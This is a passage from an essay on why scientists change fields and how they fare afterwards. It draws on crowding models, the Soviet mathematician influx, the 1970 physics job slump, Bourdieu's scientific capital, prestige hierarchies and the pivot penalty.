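In the model, newcomers to a field bring ideas that make other researchers more productive, but they also compete for the same posts and equipment, so each additional researcher adds less. If the number of researchers in a discipline grows by a proportion *m*, the value of one more researcher's work changes by (*φ* − *α*)*m* in the short run, before the supply of posts and equipment has grown. *φ* measures how strongly new ideas raise everyone's output, and *α* measures how strongly output depends on posts and equipment. Once universities have expanded posts and equipment in proportion,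 only the benefit from new ideas, *φm*, remains.

But newcomers may crowd into a few areas of a discipline. Let *m*₁ be the growth in the number of researchers in the crowded area and *m*₂ the growth elsewhere. The return to working in the crowded area, relative to the return elsewhere, then changes by

(*θ* − 1/*σ*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₂)

The first term, *θ*, is the local spillover elasticity, which measures how much an area's own stock of ideas helps the people working in it. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily work in one area can replace work in another. When substitution is difficult, *σ* is small and 1/*σ* is large, so additional results in the crowded area lose value quickly. The formula assumes that an area's stock of ideas grows in proportion to its researchers. It leaves out ideas that help the whole discipline because they raise the return in both areas equally.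 Adding posts across the discipline doesn't remove the difference between the areas either, so the crowded area remains at a disadvantage in the long run.

Researchers who were in the crowded area before the newcomers came had presumably chosen it because it suited them better than other areas. They will leave only if their loss from the crowding exceeds the burden of moving, which includes learning new techniques and finding new collaborators. The pivot penalty, a fall in the impact of the mover's papers, would add to that burden. Borjas and Doran write as if a loss greater than the burden of moving were enough to make someone leave, but by their own assumptions the loss must also cancel whatever advantage the researcher had in the old area.

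An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that *θ* is 0.2 and *σ* is 2, and that the crowded area grows by 10 percent while the rest of the discipline grows by 2 percent. The relative return to the crowded area then changes by (0.2 − 0.5) × 8 percent, or −2.4 percent. Suppose also that a researcher's work was worth 100 in that area before the growth, and would be worth 99 elsewhere both before and after it. Staying is now worth 97.6. If moving costs 1, leaving is worth 98, so the researcher leaves. If moving costs 2, leaving is worth 97, so the researcher stays, even though the loss of 2.4 is greater than the moving cost. If *θ* were 0.6, the relative return would rise by 0.8 percent, and growth would make the area more attractive.

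The direction in which researchers move is therefore evidence about which effect is stronger. If they leave an area after newcomers arrive, and nothing else has changed, the harm from competition must exceed the benefit of new ideas by more than they lose by moving.

### Soviet mathematicians after 1992

A good test needs newcomers whose specialties were unrelated to demand where they arrived. The collapse of the Soviet Union came close to providing one. Over 1,000 mathematicians, about a tenth of all Soviet mathematicians, left after 1992, and around a third of them eventually settled in the United States. Few had expected the borders to open. Soviet mathematics had also developed in relative isolation and was strong in different areas from American mathematics. Differential equations accounted for almost 18 percent of Soviet papers in the late 1980s, compared with about 5 percent of American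 ones.

Borjas and Doran used an American Mathematical Society database of publications from 1939 to 2009. The society's staff had assigned each publication to one of 73 fields. Borjas and Doran called the ten fields with the largest shares of Soviet papers "Soviet-style". They divided American mathematicians who had first published before 1992 into two groups by whether their first paper was in one of those fields.

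Before the Soviet collapse, mathematicians who started in the Soviet-style fields had a 30 to 35 percent chance of writing a given later paper outside them. By 2005 that chance had risen to about 50 percent. Those who started in the other 63 fields kept writing about a fifth of their papers in the Soviet-style ones, so the new arrivals' ideas did not attract them to those fields. After adjusting for experience and for fixed differences between individuals, Borjas and Doran found that the influx was associated with a shift of about 12 percentage points away from the Soviet-style fields.

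Immigration can't account for all of that shift. Mathematicians elsewhere also left these fields, by about 9 points, and Americans shifted only about 3 points more. Emigrants had also gone to other countries, where they raised the supply of mathematicians, weighted by past publications, by 2 percent, compared with 3.4 percent in the United States. Borjas and Doran used these differences to estimate that the American influx accounted for a shift of about 7.5 points. Their estimate assumes that any worldwide loss of interest in the topics was equal everywhere, and that the effect of immigration is proportional to the number of arrivals. It seems more reliable than the headline figure of 12 points, and it still implies a large response to a small increase in supply.

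New researchers also avoided the crowded fields. In 1989, 32.7 percent of Americans publishing their first paper did so in a Soviet-style field, but by 2007 only about 22 percent did. Competition can explain part of this drop, and the worldwide decline of these topics again explains another part. The difficulty of changing fields can't explain it, because new researchers had few skills to replace.

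Those who did move took longer to publish. For mathematicians from the Soviet-style fields, the gap before their first paper outside those fields grew from 2.3 years before 1992 to 5.1 years afterwards. For moves in the opposite direction it grew from 2.2 to 3.4 years, so part of the slowdown was general. After adjustments, the additional delay for those leaving the crowded fields was about a year. Learning a new area may have caused it, especially if many people were entering the same areas at once. But some mathematicians may have already been struggling to publish and moved for that reason, and Borjas and Doran say their study can't distinguish these explanations.

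Younger and less productive mathematicians moved more often. Borjas and Doran counted mathematicians as tenured if they first published at least ten years before 1992. The influx raised this group's chance of entering a new area by 3.5 percentage points less than it raised their juniors' chance, although a second measure of movement showed no clear difference. Productivity mattered more than seniority. On the new-area measure, the effect of the influx disappeared among mathematicians who had been publishing about 3.5 papers a year, a rate only the top one percent reached.

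Borjas and Doran concluded that the most productive mathematicians were the ones who gained from the newcomers' ideas. Having the most to lose by leaving could also explain why these mathematicians stayed, but they had shorter delays when they did move. Their conclusion is plausible, though paper counts are a crude measure of ability. If it is right, crowding changes who remains in an area as well as how many, and the people who leave are not representative of those who were there.

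### The American physics slump

The mathematicians in this study mostly changed topics, and many could do so without changing jobs. Around 1970, American physicists faced a shortage of jobs. Physics Today (2018) reports that American universities awarded 500 physics PhDs in 1955, 1,000 in 1965 and more than 1,500 in 1970, while companies and weapons laboratories advertised heavily for physicists. Then funding fell as Cold War tensions eased, and the economy slowed. Records from the American Institute of Physics (AIP) placement service show the change. The last column gives the number of applicants per job.

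| Year | Jobs listed | Applicants | Applicants per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 514 | 449 | 0.9 |
| 1968 | 253 | 989 | 3.9 |
| 1971 | 53 | 1,053 | 19.9 |

These ratios exaggerate the shortage, because employers who can fill a post easily have little reason to list it. *More Physicists than Jobs in the USA* (Europhysics News, 1971) summarized a fuller count that the physicist Lee Grodzins made for the American Physical Society. Allowing for turnover, there were about 2,000 posts for 3,000 PhDs in 1970, whereas in 1967 there had been more posts than American universities could fill.

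Physics' output of PhDs had grown by 9.5 percent a year over the previous dozen years, slightly slower than the 10.5 percent for the natural sciences as a whole. The main change was that employers stopped expanding. In the American Physical Society's *Conference on Tradition and Change in Physics Graduate Education* (1975), Grodzins reported that physics departments had hired between 1,100 and 1,200 new faculty in the fall of 1968, mostly to grow. Five years later they hired about half as many, mostly to replace junior staff. We would expect this from the arithmetic of *R*₀ when growth stops.

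In physics, unlike in mathematics, experience did not protect people from a crowded job market. Of about 1,500 new physics PhDs in 1970, around 1,100 found acceptable posts, whereas only 900 of a similar number of experienced physicists did. New PhDs were cheaper to hire and more willing to relocate, and their professors helped them find work. Many of the experienced job-seekers had been postdocs or untenured professors, or had worked in national laboratories, and had lost posts that depended on research money. Close to 40 percent of the experienced PhDs looking for work that year left physics, according to a survey with 202 replies. The two cases suggest that a secure job, rather than seniority, protects researchers from crowding.

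Students responded too. The number of new physics PhDs fell from a peak of 1,600 a year to about 1,000 by the end of the decade, according to a history from Optica, a society for optics researchers. Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, likened the pattern to a speculative bubble, because enrolments fell as sharply as they had risen.

Many physicists who stayed in the field had to wait for permanent jobs. Postdoctoral posts, once a stopgap for departments short of money and physicists short of jobs, became normal. By 2004, 67 percent of new physics PhDs expected to take one. This weakens any simple prediction that crowding drives people out, because they may instead spend years waiting in temporary posts.

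### Leaving and choosing a destination

By 1973, about 17,000 people with PhDs were working in physics. Grodzins calculated that there would have been at least 23,000 if the field had kept growing. Very few of the missing 6,000 were unemployed. About 45 percent of the physicists working outside physics were in engineering, 10 percent were in the biosciences and 6 percent were in computing. Nearly 1,000 had left the sciences altogether.

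Crowding in physics does not explain why so many more physicists went into engineering than into biology. How much they had to learn probably explains much of the difference, since they could use more of what they already knew in electrical or nuclear engineering. The number of openings must also have mattered. Physicists' attitudes may also have been an obstacle. Strassenburg reported in 1970 that industrial employers were complaining of physicists' overspecialization and disdain for applied research.

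Even the claim that nearly half went into engineering depends on who counts as an engineer. A separate AIP survey found 770 physicists in engineering, compared with 2,750 in the data Grodzins preferred, largely because the survey still counted many people in electronics and nuclear engineering as physicists. Some of these people had changed employer and job title but still did much the same work. The totals also include physicists who would have moved without a slump.

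Crowding in one area of a discipline is weak evidence that scientists there will leave the discipline. Grodzins warned in 1971 that at least three quarters of the students then training in particle physics would have to find work outside that area. But particle physicists made up 11 percent of all physics PhDs and only 10 percent of those who had left physics by 1973. Some may have moved to other areas of physics, as the mathematicians did within mathematics.

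Borjas and Doran's results are even less informative about which fields mathematicians move to. Their main analysis grouped the 63 other fields together, so a move into statistics counted the same as a move into logic. The citation data suggest that moves within mathematics are not easy, because mathematicians cite so little outside their own and a few neighbouring fields that almost all pairs of fields are about equally far apart.

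Changing discipline usually also means finding a new post, so we would expect far fewer people to change discipline than topic for the same loss. But a physicist with no prospect of a post in physics has less to give up, so a slump can push people into another discipline when a gradual fall in returns would not. Borjas and Doran also warn that tenure and a fairly fixed number of posts make universities unlike other labour markets, so their estimates may not apply where employers can create posts as talent arrives.

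### Physics, mathematics and neuroscience in 2025 and 2026

The number of people entering American physics is falling again. *Federal Funding and Visa Uncertainty Shape Fall 2026 Graduate Admissions* (Mulvey and Owens, 2026) reports that first-year enrolment at PhD-granting departments dropped by 8 percent, or 270 students, in the fall of 2025. Apart from the pandemic, this was the largest one-year decline since 1994. International enrolment dropped by 11 percent and domestic enrolment by 5 percent. For the fall of 2026, 55 percent of the 81 PhD-granting departments that answered a survey had made fewer offers to international students, while offers to US students changed little overall.

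Money explains part of this. AIP's *Estimated Decline in New Graduate Physics Program Enrollments, Fall 2025* (2025) found that 30 percent of departments had planned a smaller intake, and over half of those blamed lost or uncertain federal funding. But visa difficulties were the main reason that foreign students who had accepted places did not arrive. These difficulties are unrelated to crowding, so the smaller fall among domestic students better indicates how much the field's own prospects have worsened.

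Before these changes, the total number of faculty was stable. AIP's *The State of the Academic Workforce in Physics and Astronomy, 2000-2024* (2025) reports that from 2022 to 2024 faculty numbers rose 4 percent in physics departments that grant PhDs and fell 7 percent in those that grant only bachelor's degrees. Since then, AIP (2026) has reported a record increase in the share of new physics PhDs who leave the United States. In the earlier slump, 14 percent of the physics graduates of 1970 also went abroad. Some of those leaving today may be doing so to stay in physics.

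The evidence for mathematics and neuroscience is less direct. The National Science Foundation (NSF) supports much of the federally funded research in mathematics, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) support much of American neuroscience. botwerks' *so much winning, the science edition* (2026), a link blog, quotes an article that says both agencies were awarding about three quarters of their usual number of grants. The NIH issued 120 calls for particular kinds of research in 2025 and 14 by the middle of March 2026, compared with as many as 850 a year in the past. Angry Bear's *America is abandoning science* (2026), another blog post, says Congress had mostly ignored the budget cuts proposed for 2026. Researchers may therefore have had trouble getting money even where the budget survived.

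The same fall in grants should affect the two fields differently. Mathematicians seldom need grants to prove theorems, as Borjas and Doran note, so they can continue their research if they keep their posts. A neuroscientist who loses a grant may not be able to pay for a laboratory. Competition for posts was already severe in the life sciences. *Predicting academic career outcomes by predoctoral publication record* cites older estimates that 14 percent of PhDs in the biological sciences held a tenure-track post five to six years after graduating, compared with 21 percent in physics.

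General hiring figures are a poor guide to the job market in a particular field. Higher Ed Dive reported a surge in tenured faculty hiring across American universities in 2025, after nearly a decade of declines and modest growth. But in economics, advertisements for full-time academic posts in the United States fell by a third that year, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economics job market update* (2025). Hiring in mathematics or neuroscience could have followed either pattern.

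Experienced scientists are also looking for work outside government. About 10,000 people with PhDs in science and technology have left federal jobs since the 2024 election, according to Scientific American's *Inside U.S. labs at a moment of fear—and unexpected promise* (2026). Judging by the slump of 1970, they may have a harder time finding research posts than new graduates do.

Smaller doctoral classes will not reduce competition for jobs until they graduate. Graduate enrolment in physics began to fall around 1966, but the number of new PhDs kept rising until about 1970, so the largest classes graduated into the worst market. People now partway through a doctorate could be in a similar position. If they leave their field, whether they move to AI alignment will depend partly on its pay and on how many others apply. Studies of scientists who changed field will not include would-be physicists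 who never start a doctorate, such as a student who takes a software job in 2026 because a physics department cut its places.

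## Prestige hierarchies and scientific capital

Crowding can give researchers a reason to leave a field, but it doesn't explain how their new colleagues will receive them. A famous physicist and a physics student who move into ecology in the same year may get very different receptions. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's theory is relevant here because it treats a scientist's standing as a kind of capital, earned in one field, that the scientist may try to use in another.

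Bourdieu set out the theory in *La spécificité du champ scientifique et les conditions sociales du progrès* (1975). Another version, from 1976, has appeared in Portuguese as *O campo científico* and in Spanish as *El campo científico*.

### Science as a competition for authority

For Bourdieu, a field is an area of social life, such as art, religion or science, in which people compete from unequal positions for something that matters there. He used the word for single disciplines as well as for science as a whole. Scientists compete for scientific authority, the recognized capacity to speak and act legitimately on scientific matters. Bourdieu held that this authority always mixes technical ability with social power. When a professor's opinion settles an argument, for example, the others can't fully separate the influence of the professor's knowledge from that of the professor's rank.

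Like Merton and Hagstrom before him, Bourdieu treated recognition as the reward for research, but he put more weight on the rivalry between scientists and the people who grant it. In an advanced science, only other specialists can judge a result, and they are also the scientist's competitors, so they have the least reason to accept it without challenging it. Scientists who appeal to anyone else discredit themselves. Bourdieu quotes the editor of a leading American physics journal announcing that the journal would reject papers whose contents had already appeared in the newspapers.

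In *Science of Science and Reflexivity*, based on his last lectures at the Collège de France, Bourdieu argued that science can progress even though scientists struggle for power, because they must convince their most competent and critical competitors. Self-interest gives scientists a reason to find each other's mistakes.

Scientists also compete over what counts as good science. In *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason*, Bourdieu (1991) gives the example of people who run large social research organizations and present big random samples and statistical analysis as the right method for everyone, a standard that favours organizations like theirs. Even if he is right, big samples may also be the right method for many questions, so knowing who gains from a standard doesn't settle whether it is a good one.

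Bourdieu treated the choice of a research problem as an investment. Scientists gather around the problems their colleagues consider most important, because solving one brings the most recognition. Competition then lowers the average return, and some scientists move to less prestigious problems with fewer rivals. Borjas and Doran's model of crowding works in much the same way, but Bourdieu also applied the reasoning to moves between disciplines. He suggested that scientists may take their capital to a field of lower standing because weaker competition there promises a higher return.

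Bourdieu thought that scientists usually choose problems by an acquired feel for which ones are worth their time, not by calculating the gain in prestige. A change of topic that helps their careers can therefore feel to them like a change of conviction. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test by interview, because a physicist could sincerely deny caring about prestige and still fit the theory.

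### Recognition and institutional power

Bourdieu divided scientific capital into two forms. One is recognition by peers for particular successes, mainly for solving problems that the field regards as legitimate. The other is institutional power, which a university or similar body gives a scientist, including influence over who gets trained and appointed. A young mathematician who has just proved a famous conjecture may have much recognition but no say over appointments, while a dean who has published little for twenty years may have the reverse. Bourdieu kept this division in later work, including *Social uses of science* (2019), an edition of a 1997 lecture.

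Recognition tends to turn into institutional power over time. A scientist with a celebrated result may get a professorship and later a seat on the committees that distribute money, and can then use both against the ideas of younger rivals. Power can also be mistaken for recognition, because people who judge a scientist's work usually know where that scientist trained and works. Bourdieu thought this happens most in fields with little autonomy, where outsiders such as churches, governments or companies have more influence over what counts as good work.

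### Succession and subversion

Newcomers have less capital than the people already in a field, and Bourdieu described two strategies for gaining more. Succession means working on accepted problems with accepted methods, which limits originality but offers a fairly predictable career. Subversion means trying to change the standards by which the field judges its members. Bourdieu considered this far more demanding and risky, since newcomers gain capital this way only if the field adopts their standards.

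The strategies also differ in how scientists gain authority. A successor gives recognition to established scientists and later receives it from them. For example, a doctoral student might extend a supervisor's method, credit the supervisor and get a strong reference. A student who rejects the method breaks off this exchange, so they can't expect the reference and must persuade other scientists to credit them instead of the supervisor.

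Bourdieu argued that scientific revolutions come from the newcomers who are richest in scientific capital, rather than from the people with the least to lose. As a science accumulates knowledge and equipment, people need more training even to take part in its disputes. He thought the founders of new fields had nearly always held a lot of capital but were out of place for some other reason, such as a class or ethnic background that was unusual in their profession.

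Bourdieu's main example of a rebel is less convincing. He followed the sociologist Lewis Feuer in contrasting Albert Einstein, who belonged to a circle of rebellious young intellectuals outside official science, with Henri Poincaré, a respected French professor who favoured orderly reform. Feuer suggested that France produced fewer scientific rebels because its best science graduates quickly got senior posts in the army and civil engineering. But Einstein was working in a patent office in 1905, and it is hard to count him among the newcomers with the most scientific capital unless his scientific training gave him that capital. It is also easy to find signs in someone's biography that they were "out of place" once they have started a revolution.

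The choice between succession and subversion matters less in the most advanced sciences. Bourdieu thought physicists of his time could overturn accepted results during an ordinary career, using equipment and training from established institutions. The two strategies should therefore differ most in fields that have not yet settled on their methods.

### Which assets travel

Scientists who change field face another difficulty, because capital works only where people accept it. In a summary of one of his courses, Bourdieu wrote that there are as many kinds of capital as there are fields, although economic and cultural capital have some effect in all of them. In another summary, he wrote that symbolic capital, such as prestige, exists only for people who have learned to perceive it. Ecologists may know that a Nobel Prize is important but not which physics prizes rank next.

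Some assets should therefore remain useful after a change of field. Mathematical skill is useful in many sciences, and people in most disciplines recognize the name of a famous university. Personal fame helps if it has spread beyond the old field. Knowledge of that field's unsolved problems has little use elsewhere, and a network of contacts helps only if it includes people in the new field. The trust a scientist has earned from journal referees through years of careful papers is almost useless if the scientist now submits to journals with different referees.

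Suppose a senior theoretical physicist and a doctoral student in the same department are both thinking of moving into ecology. The table gives each asset an invented value before and after the move.

| Asset | Theorist, before | Theorist, after | Student, before | Student, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical skill | 20 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| The university's name | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Personal fame | 25 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
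| Knowledge of open problems in physics | 25 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Contacts and referees' trust | 25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 35 | 25 | 20 |

The theorist would lose 65 percent of the total and the student only 20 percent, so the student has less reason to stay in physics. But the theorist would still arrive in ecology with more scientific capital than the student. The most productive mathematicians in Borjas and Doran's study rarely left their crowded areas, and they may have been in a position like the theorist's.

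The two would also depend on ecologists to different degrees. A theorist with tenure can publish on ecology, and tell ecologists that their methods are wrong, while still drawing a salary from physicists. The student needs a job from ecologists, who will never have heard of the supervisor writing the recommendation letter. We would expect the student to look for an ecologist to work under, which is a strategy of succession, and the theorist to be freer to attempt subversion.

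Bourdieu never put capital on a single scale like this, and probably no such scale exists, because each value depends on who is judging. Ecologists who distrust mathematical models might value the theorist's skill at 5, while those who want more models might value it at 40.

### The order of the disciplines

The direction of a move between disciplines matters only if some have more prestige than others. Bourdieu assumed that they do, and that this hierarchy strongly influences which discipline people choose. He also called it naive to establish the hierarchy by asking experts to rank fields, since every expert has an interest in the result. His objection applies to much of the evidence.

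Studies of the "hierarchy of the sciences" have mostly measured things other than prestige, such as how often papers report positive results. Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, examined 2,434 papers that tested a hypothesis, drawn from many disciplines. If researchers in "softer" sciences have more freedom to follow their biases, they should report more positive results. The odds that a paper supported its hypothesis were 2.3 times higher in the social sciences than in the physical sciences. They were about five times higher in psychology and psychiatry, and in economics and business, than in space science.

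Social scientists might also test hypotheses they already have good reason to believe, which would raise their rate of success without any bias. The sociologist Stephen Cole, in *The Hierarchy of the Sciences?* (1983), found no systematic difference between higher and lower sciences in how much researchers agreed about current work. Even if Fanelli's interpretation is right, "hardness" is a poor guide to prestige, because economics is prestigious but ranks near the soft end.

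Economists see their place very differently. *The Superiority of Economists* (Fourcade, Ollion and Algan, 2015) describes a pecking order among the social sciences with economics apparently at the top. It cites a survey from the early 2000s in which 77 percent of graduate students in elite economics programmes agreed that economics was the most scientific of the social sciences. These students have a stake in the answer, as did the judges Bourdieu warned about. The result is good evidence that economists are confident in their field, but it doesn't show that anyone else shares their opinion.

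Citations are better evidence because they also reflect how people outside economics behave. Fourcade and colleagues compared economics with political science and sociology, mainly in the United States. They found that the leading American political science journal cited the top 25 economics journals more than five times as often as the leading American economics journal cited the top 25 in political science. We would expect this if political scientists looked up to economists. But they may also cite economics because it helps them study taxes or voting, and we can't tell respect from usefulness by counting citations.

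Pay is another possible sign of standing, but it doesn't always match prestige. Fourcade and colleagues quote a remark that economists "earn more and have better career prospects" than physicists and mathematicians, yet few people would infer that economics has more scientific prestige than physics. A physicist who moves to economics could therefore gain money but lose standing.

### The order of the departments

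Departments within a discipline also have a prestige order, and the evidence for it is much stronger. Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore (2015), in *Systematic inequality and hierarchy in faculty hiring networks*, recorded where nearly 19,000 professors in 461 North American departments of computer science, business and history had earned their doctorates. For each discipline, they ranked institutions so that as few professors as possible worked at a higher-ranked institution than the one where they had trained.

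A quarter of the institutions had trained between 71 and 86 percent of the professors, depending on the discipline. Only 9 to 14 percent of professors worked at an institution that ranked above the one that had trained them, partly because of how the ranking method works. The concentration of training doesn't depend on the ranking, however, and a larger study, *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), also found it. The study covered tenure-track professors from 2011 to 2020 at all American universities that grant PhDs. About 80 percent of those with American doctorates had trained at 20.4 percent of the universities.

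These networks compare historians only with other historians, so they don't show whether computer science has higher standing than history. A discipline could have high or low standing regardless of how much its departments differ in prestige. Economics seems to have both high standing and a steep internal hierarchy. The economist Paul Krugman, quoted on Fourcade's work in Bruegel's *The superiority of economists*, wrote of "steep gradients of prestige" among economists.

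A person who changes discipline can come from a prestigious discipline but a little-known university, or the reverse. An economist from a little-known university might bring the authority of economics to sociology, while a sociologist from Harvard brings the authority of Harvard. If both do well in sociology, we can't tell which kind of prestige helped unless we also follow economists from Harvard and sociologists from little-known universities.

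### Moving down and moving up

Bourdieu's theory implies that moving down the order of disciplines has different outcomes from moving up. People who move down should bring authority with them and be able to press their old methods on new colleagues. Bourdieu used Ben-David and Collins's account of German psychology as an example, because physiology had higher standing than philosophy. In an article on the hierarchy of research topics, Bourdieu (1975) wrote that some scientific revolutions came from applying habits of work from the most established areas to less valued ones. Sociologists of scientific movements likewise expect high-status scientists to lead such movements.

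Scientists who move into a more prestigious field need recognition from its members, who rank the newcomers' old discipline below their own and compete with them. The members lose little by withholding that recognition. Economists, for example, may find an anthropologist's work on markets interesting and still not call it economics.

Other theories make different predictions. If scientists judged work purely on its merits, it would make no difference whether someone had moved up or down the prestige hierarchy. In the crowding model, the direction of a move matters only because it affects how many openings there are and how much retraining is needed. Comparing how equally good work is received from people who moved up and people who moved down would help to decide between these theories, and studies of how newcomers' papers fare provide part of that comparison.

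Hiring rules do not simply follow the prestige order. Hammarfelt noted that economics departments are more open to outsiders than history departments. If economics has higher standing than history, Bourdieu's theory seems to predict that its departments would be less open. But outsiders must first publish in economics journals, which economists edit and referee, so economists may reject their work before they are considered for a job.

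Scientists from a high-status field aren't guaranteed a welcome in a lower-status one. German philosophers petitioned to keep experimental psychologists out of their chairs, with good reason, since a new method can devalue the training of everyone who uses the old one. Newcomers from a higher-status field probably do best where some people already in the field want what they bring. Bourdieu explained social scientists' passionate interest in the natural sciences as part of a struggle over how to judge social science. A sociologist who wants more mathematics in sociology has a reason to support a physicist who brings it, while one who works by interviewing people may not.

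The difference between moving up and moving down should be greatest when people enter young fields. Bourdieu thought that as a science accumulates knowledge, it becomes harder to enter, and competence counts for more relative to other kinds of authority. A famous outsider who claims a theorem in number theory still has to produce a proof. In a field with few settled methods, people have fewer ways to judge an outsider's claims and may rely more on the outsider's fame.

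### Is the explanation circular?

If the theoretical physicist moves into ecology, a follower of Bourdieu can explain success by saying that the physicist's capital kept its value, and failure by saying that it lost its value. An explanation that fits either outcome so easily explains very little. The problem is worst when researchers measure capital by citations, posts and prizes, since these are also the successes that capital is supposed to explain.

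The best reply is to measure capital before the success. Bourdieu treated a scientist's degree as initial capital, and people earn degrees from famous universities before they have produced much research. A researcher could record where a group of scientists who changed field had trained and how other scientists regarded their old discipline, predict how well each would do in the new one, and then check the predictions.

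But famous universities also select able students, who might do well without the university's name. Researchers usually try to correct for this by comparing people with similar publication records. Bourdieu objected that a prestigious degree encourages its holder to choose more ambitious problems and affects how much they publish, so this comparison removes part of the effect it is meant to measure. The objection is sound, but without any adjustment, some of the success due to ability would be attributed to scientific capital.

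An experiment can avoid the difficulty by keeping the work the same and changing the name on it. For *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known research associate. More than 20 percent of reviewers who saw the laureate's name recommended accepting the paper, compared with less than 2 percent of those who saw only the associate's.

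So a name can affect how scientists judge a piece of work, whatever its quality. This answers the objection that capital is just another word for success. It doesn't show how much a name counts in a distant field, because the laureate, Vernon Smith, won his prize in economics, which is close to finance. To test Bourdieu's claim about direction, someone could send the same ecology paper to two groups of ecologists, with a physicist's name on one group's copies and an equally famous sociologist's name on the other's.

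## How well newcomers from other fields do

Large publication databases show that most newcomers to a field do worse than the stories of famous outsiders suggest. Many people think newcomers have an advantage because they know different things from established researchers. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* argues that many of the biggest scientific leaps began when an outsider noticed a puzzle, brought in a method or sketched a new theory.

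### The marginality thesis

Sociologists call an older version of this belief the marginality thesis, which holds that scientists at the edge of a field are more likely to innovate. They may know methods that insiders don't, and they have less to lose by contradicting accepted views. Kuhn wrote that the inventors of new paradigms were almost always very young or very new to the field. Bourdieu also expected newcomers to make revolutions, but specifically the newcomers with the most scientific capital.

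Thomas Gieryn and Richard Hirsh challenged the thesis in *Marginality and innovation in science* (1983). The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton replied with a note titled "Is the marginality effect all that marginal?" Handberg also replied, and Gieryn and Hirsh answered both.

Famous examples can't show whether outsiders innovate more often than insiders. A scientist can count as marginal for being young, foreign, trained in another discipline or employed at a minor university, and most innovators probably fit at least one of these descriptions. We also need to know about the marginal scientists who discovered nothing important. If half the innovators in a field came from outside it, but so did half its members, outsiders were no more likely than insiders to innovate.

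Simonton's *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of his publications, summarizes a 1986 study of 314 famous people from many walks of life. It found that the most eminent had neither typical nor marginal biographies, though if anything their biographies were slightly more typical than those of the rest. But everyone in the study was already famous, and having an unusual childhood is different from being new to a field.

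The thesis has better support from contests in which organizations publish scientific problems for anyone to solve. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* analysed 166 contests involving over 12,000 scientists. Solvers were more likely to win when their expertise was further from the problem's field. Women, who were more often outside the scientific establishment, did significantly better than men.

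But these contests remove much of what makes changing field hard. Someone else has already found a problem worth solving and explained it to people outside the field, and the solver doesn't need a job in the field. Scientists also choose which contests to enter, so a chemist who attempts a biology problem may already have a technique that suits it. The results are good evidence that outsiders can solve well-defined problems, but a scientist who moves into a new field must usually find the problems too.

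### How to measure a pivot

Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, published in *Nature* in 2025, studied how papers fare when their authors move away from their earlier work. They compared the journals a paper cites with the journals its author cited over the previous three years. If **p** is the list of past citation counts, with one number for each journal, and **n** is the same list for the new paper, then

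pivot size = 1 − (**p** · **n**) / (|**p**| × |**n**|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. Its numerator is the sum, over all journals, of the product of the two counts for each journal. Its denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts.

Suppose that a physicist has cited only three journals, and is considering three possible papers:

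| Journal | Past citations | Close paper | Mixed paper | Distant paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics journal | 30 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| General science journal | 40 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Ecology journal | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Pivot size | | 0 | 0.36 | 1 |

For the mixed paper, only the general science journal appears in both lists, so the top of the fraction is 40 × 8, or 320. The lengths are 50 and 10, so the similarity is 320 ÷ (50 × 10), or 0.64, and the pivot is 1 − 0.64, or 0.36. The close paper has a pivot of 0 because it cites the same journals in the same proportions as before. For a paper with several authors, Hill and colleagues averaged the authors' pivots.

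The measure depends on the knowledge a paper uses, and only indirectly on its subject. A physicist who applies physics to ecology and cites both literatures gets a middling score. Role hybridization, such as Wundt's experiments in philosophy, would probably count as a smaller change than converting completely to the new field.

### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues called a paper highly cited if it was in the top 5 percent for its field and year. Among 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, 7.4 percent of those with the smallest pivots were highly cited, compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest. This penalty for larger pivots appeared in 93.5 percent of the 153 fields with enough papers to test, and in most of them it grew over time. Inventors' patents showed a similar pattern.

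Part of this gap could arise because different people write the two kinds of paper, so Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person. For papers from 2010, going from a pivot of 0 to a pivot of 1 was associated with a 7.8 percentage point lower chance of being highly cited. Within one person's work, the difference was 5.3 points, so about a third of the gap seems to reflect who pivots.

Studies of published papers also leave out work that was never published. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018, which are papers that authors post online before a journal accepts them. Nearly all the preprints with the smallest pivots became published articles within five years, but the publication rate was about 35 percent lower for those with the largest pivots. If the same reduction applied to distant papers generally, about 1.4 percent of them would be both published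 and highly cited, instead of 2.2 percent.

### Lost reputation or missing expertise

Scientists who change field may do worse because they are unknown to their new colleagues, or because they don't know the new subject well enough. Hill and colleagues tested the first explanation by comparing papers that the same author published in the same journal, which should have much the same readers. The penalty for moving was only 26 percent smaller than when they compared the same author's papers across journals.

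That isn't a clean measure of reputation. A weak paper may end up in a less widely read journal, so comparing papers within a journal also removes some differences in quality. And a broad journal's readers may include physicists and ecologists who have never heard of each other's leading researchers.

Loss of an established reputation can't explain why young scientists also face a penalty for changing field, since they have little reputation to lose. Hill and colleagues found the penalty even among people who had first published no more than three years earlier. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes were at a disadvantage in admissions if they were changing discipline. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to have exceptional success as researchers.

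There was also suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline removed about three quarters of the disadvantage in admissions. This fits both explanations, because such a letter might persuade a committee that the applicant knows the subject, or it might only show that someone the committee trusts likes the applicant.

The tests of whether newcomers do worse because they lack expertise are less direct. If they do, collaborators should be able to supply some of the missing knowledge. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors did write more successful papers, but Hill and colleagues found a penalty for changing field in every kind of team.

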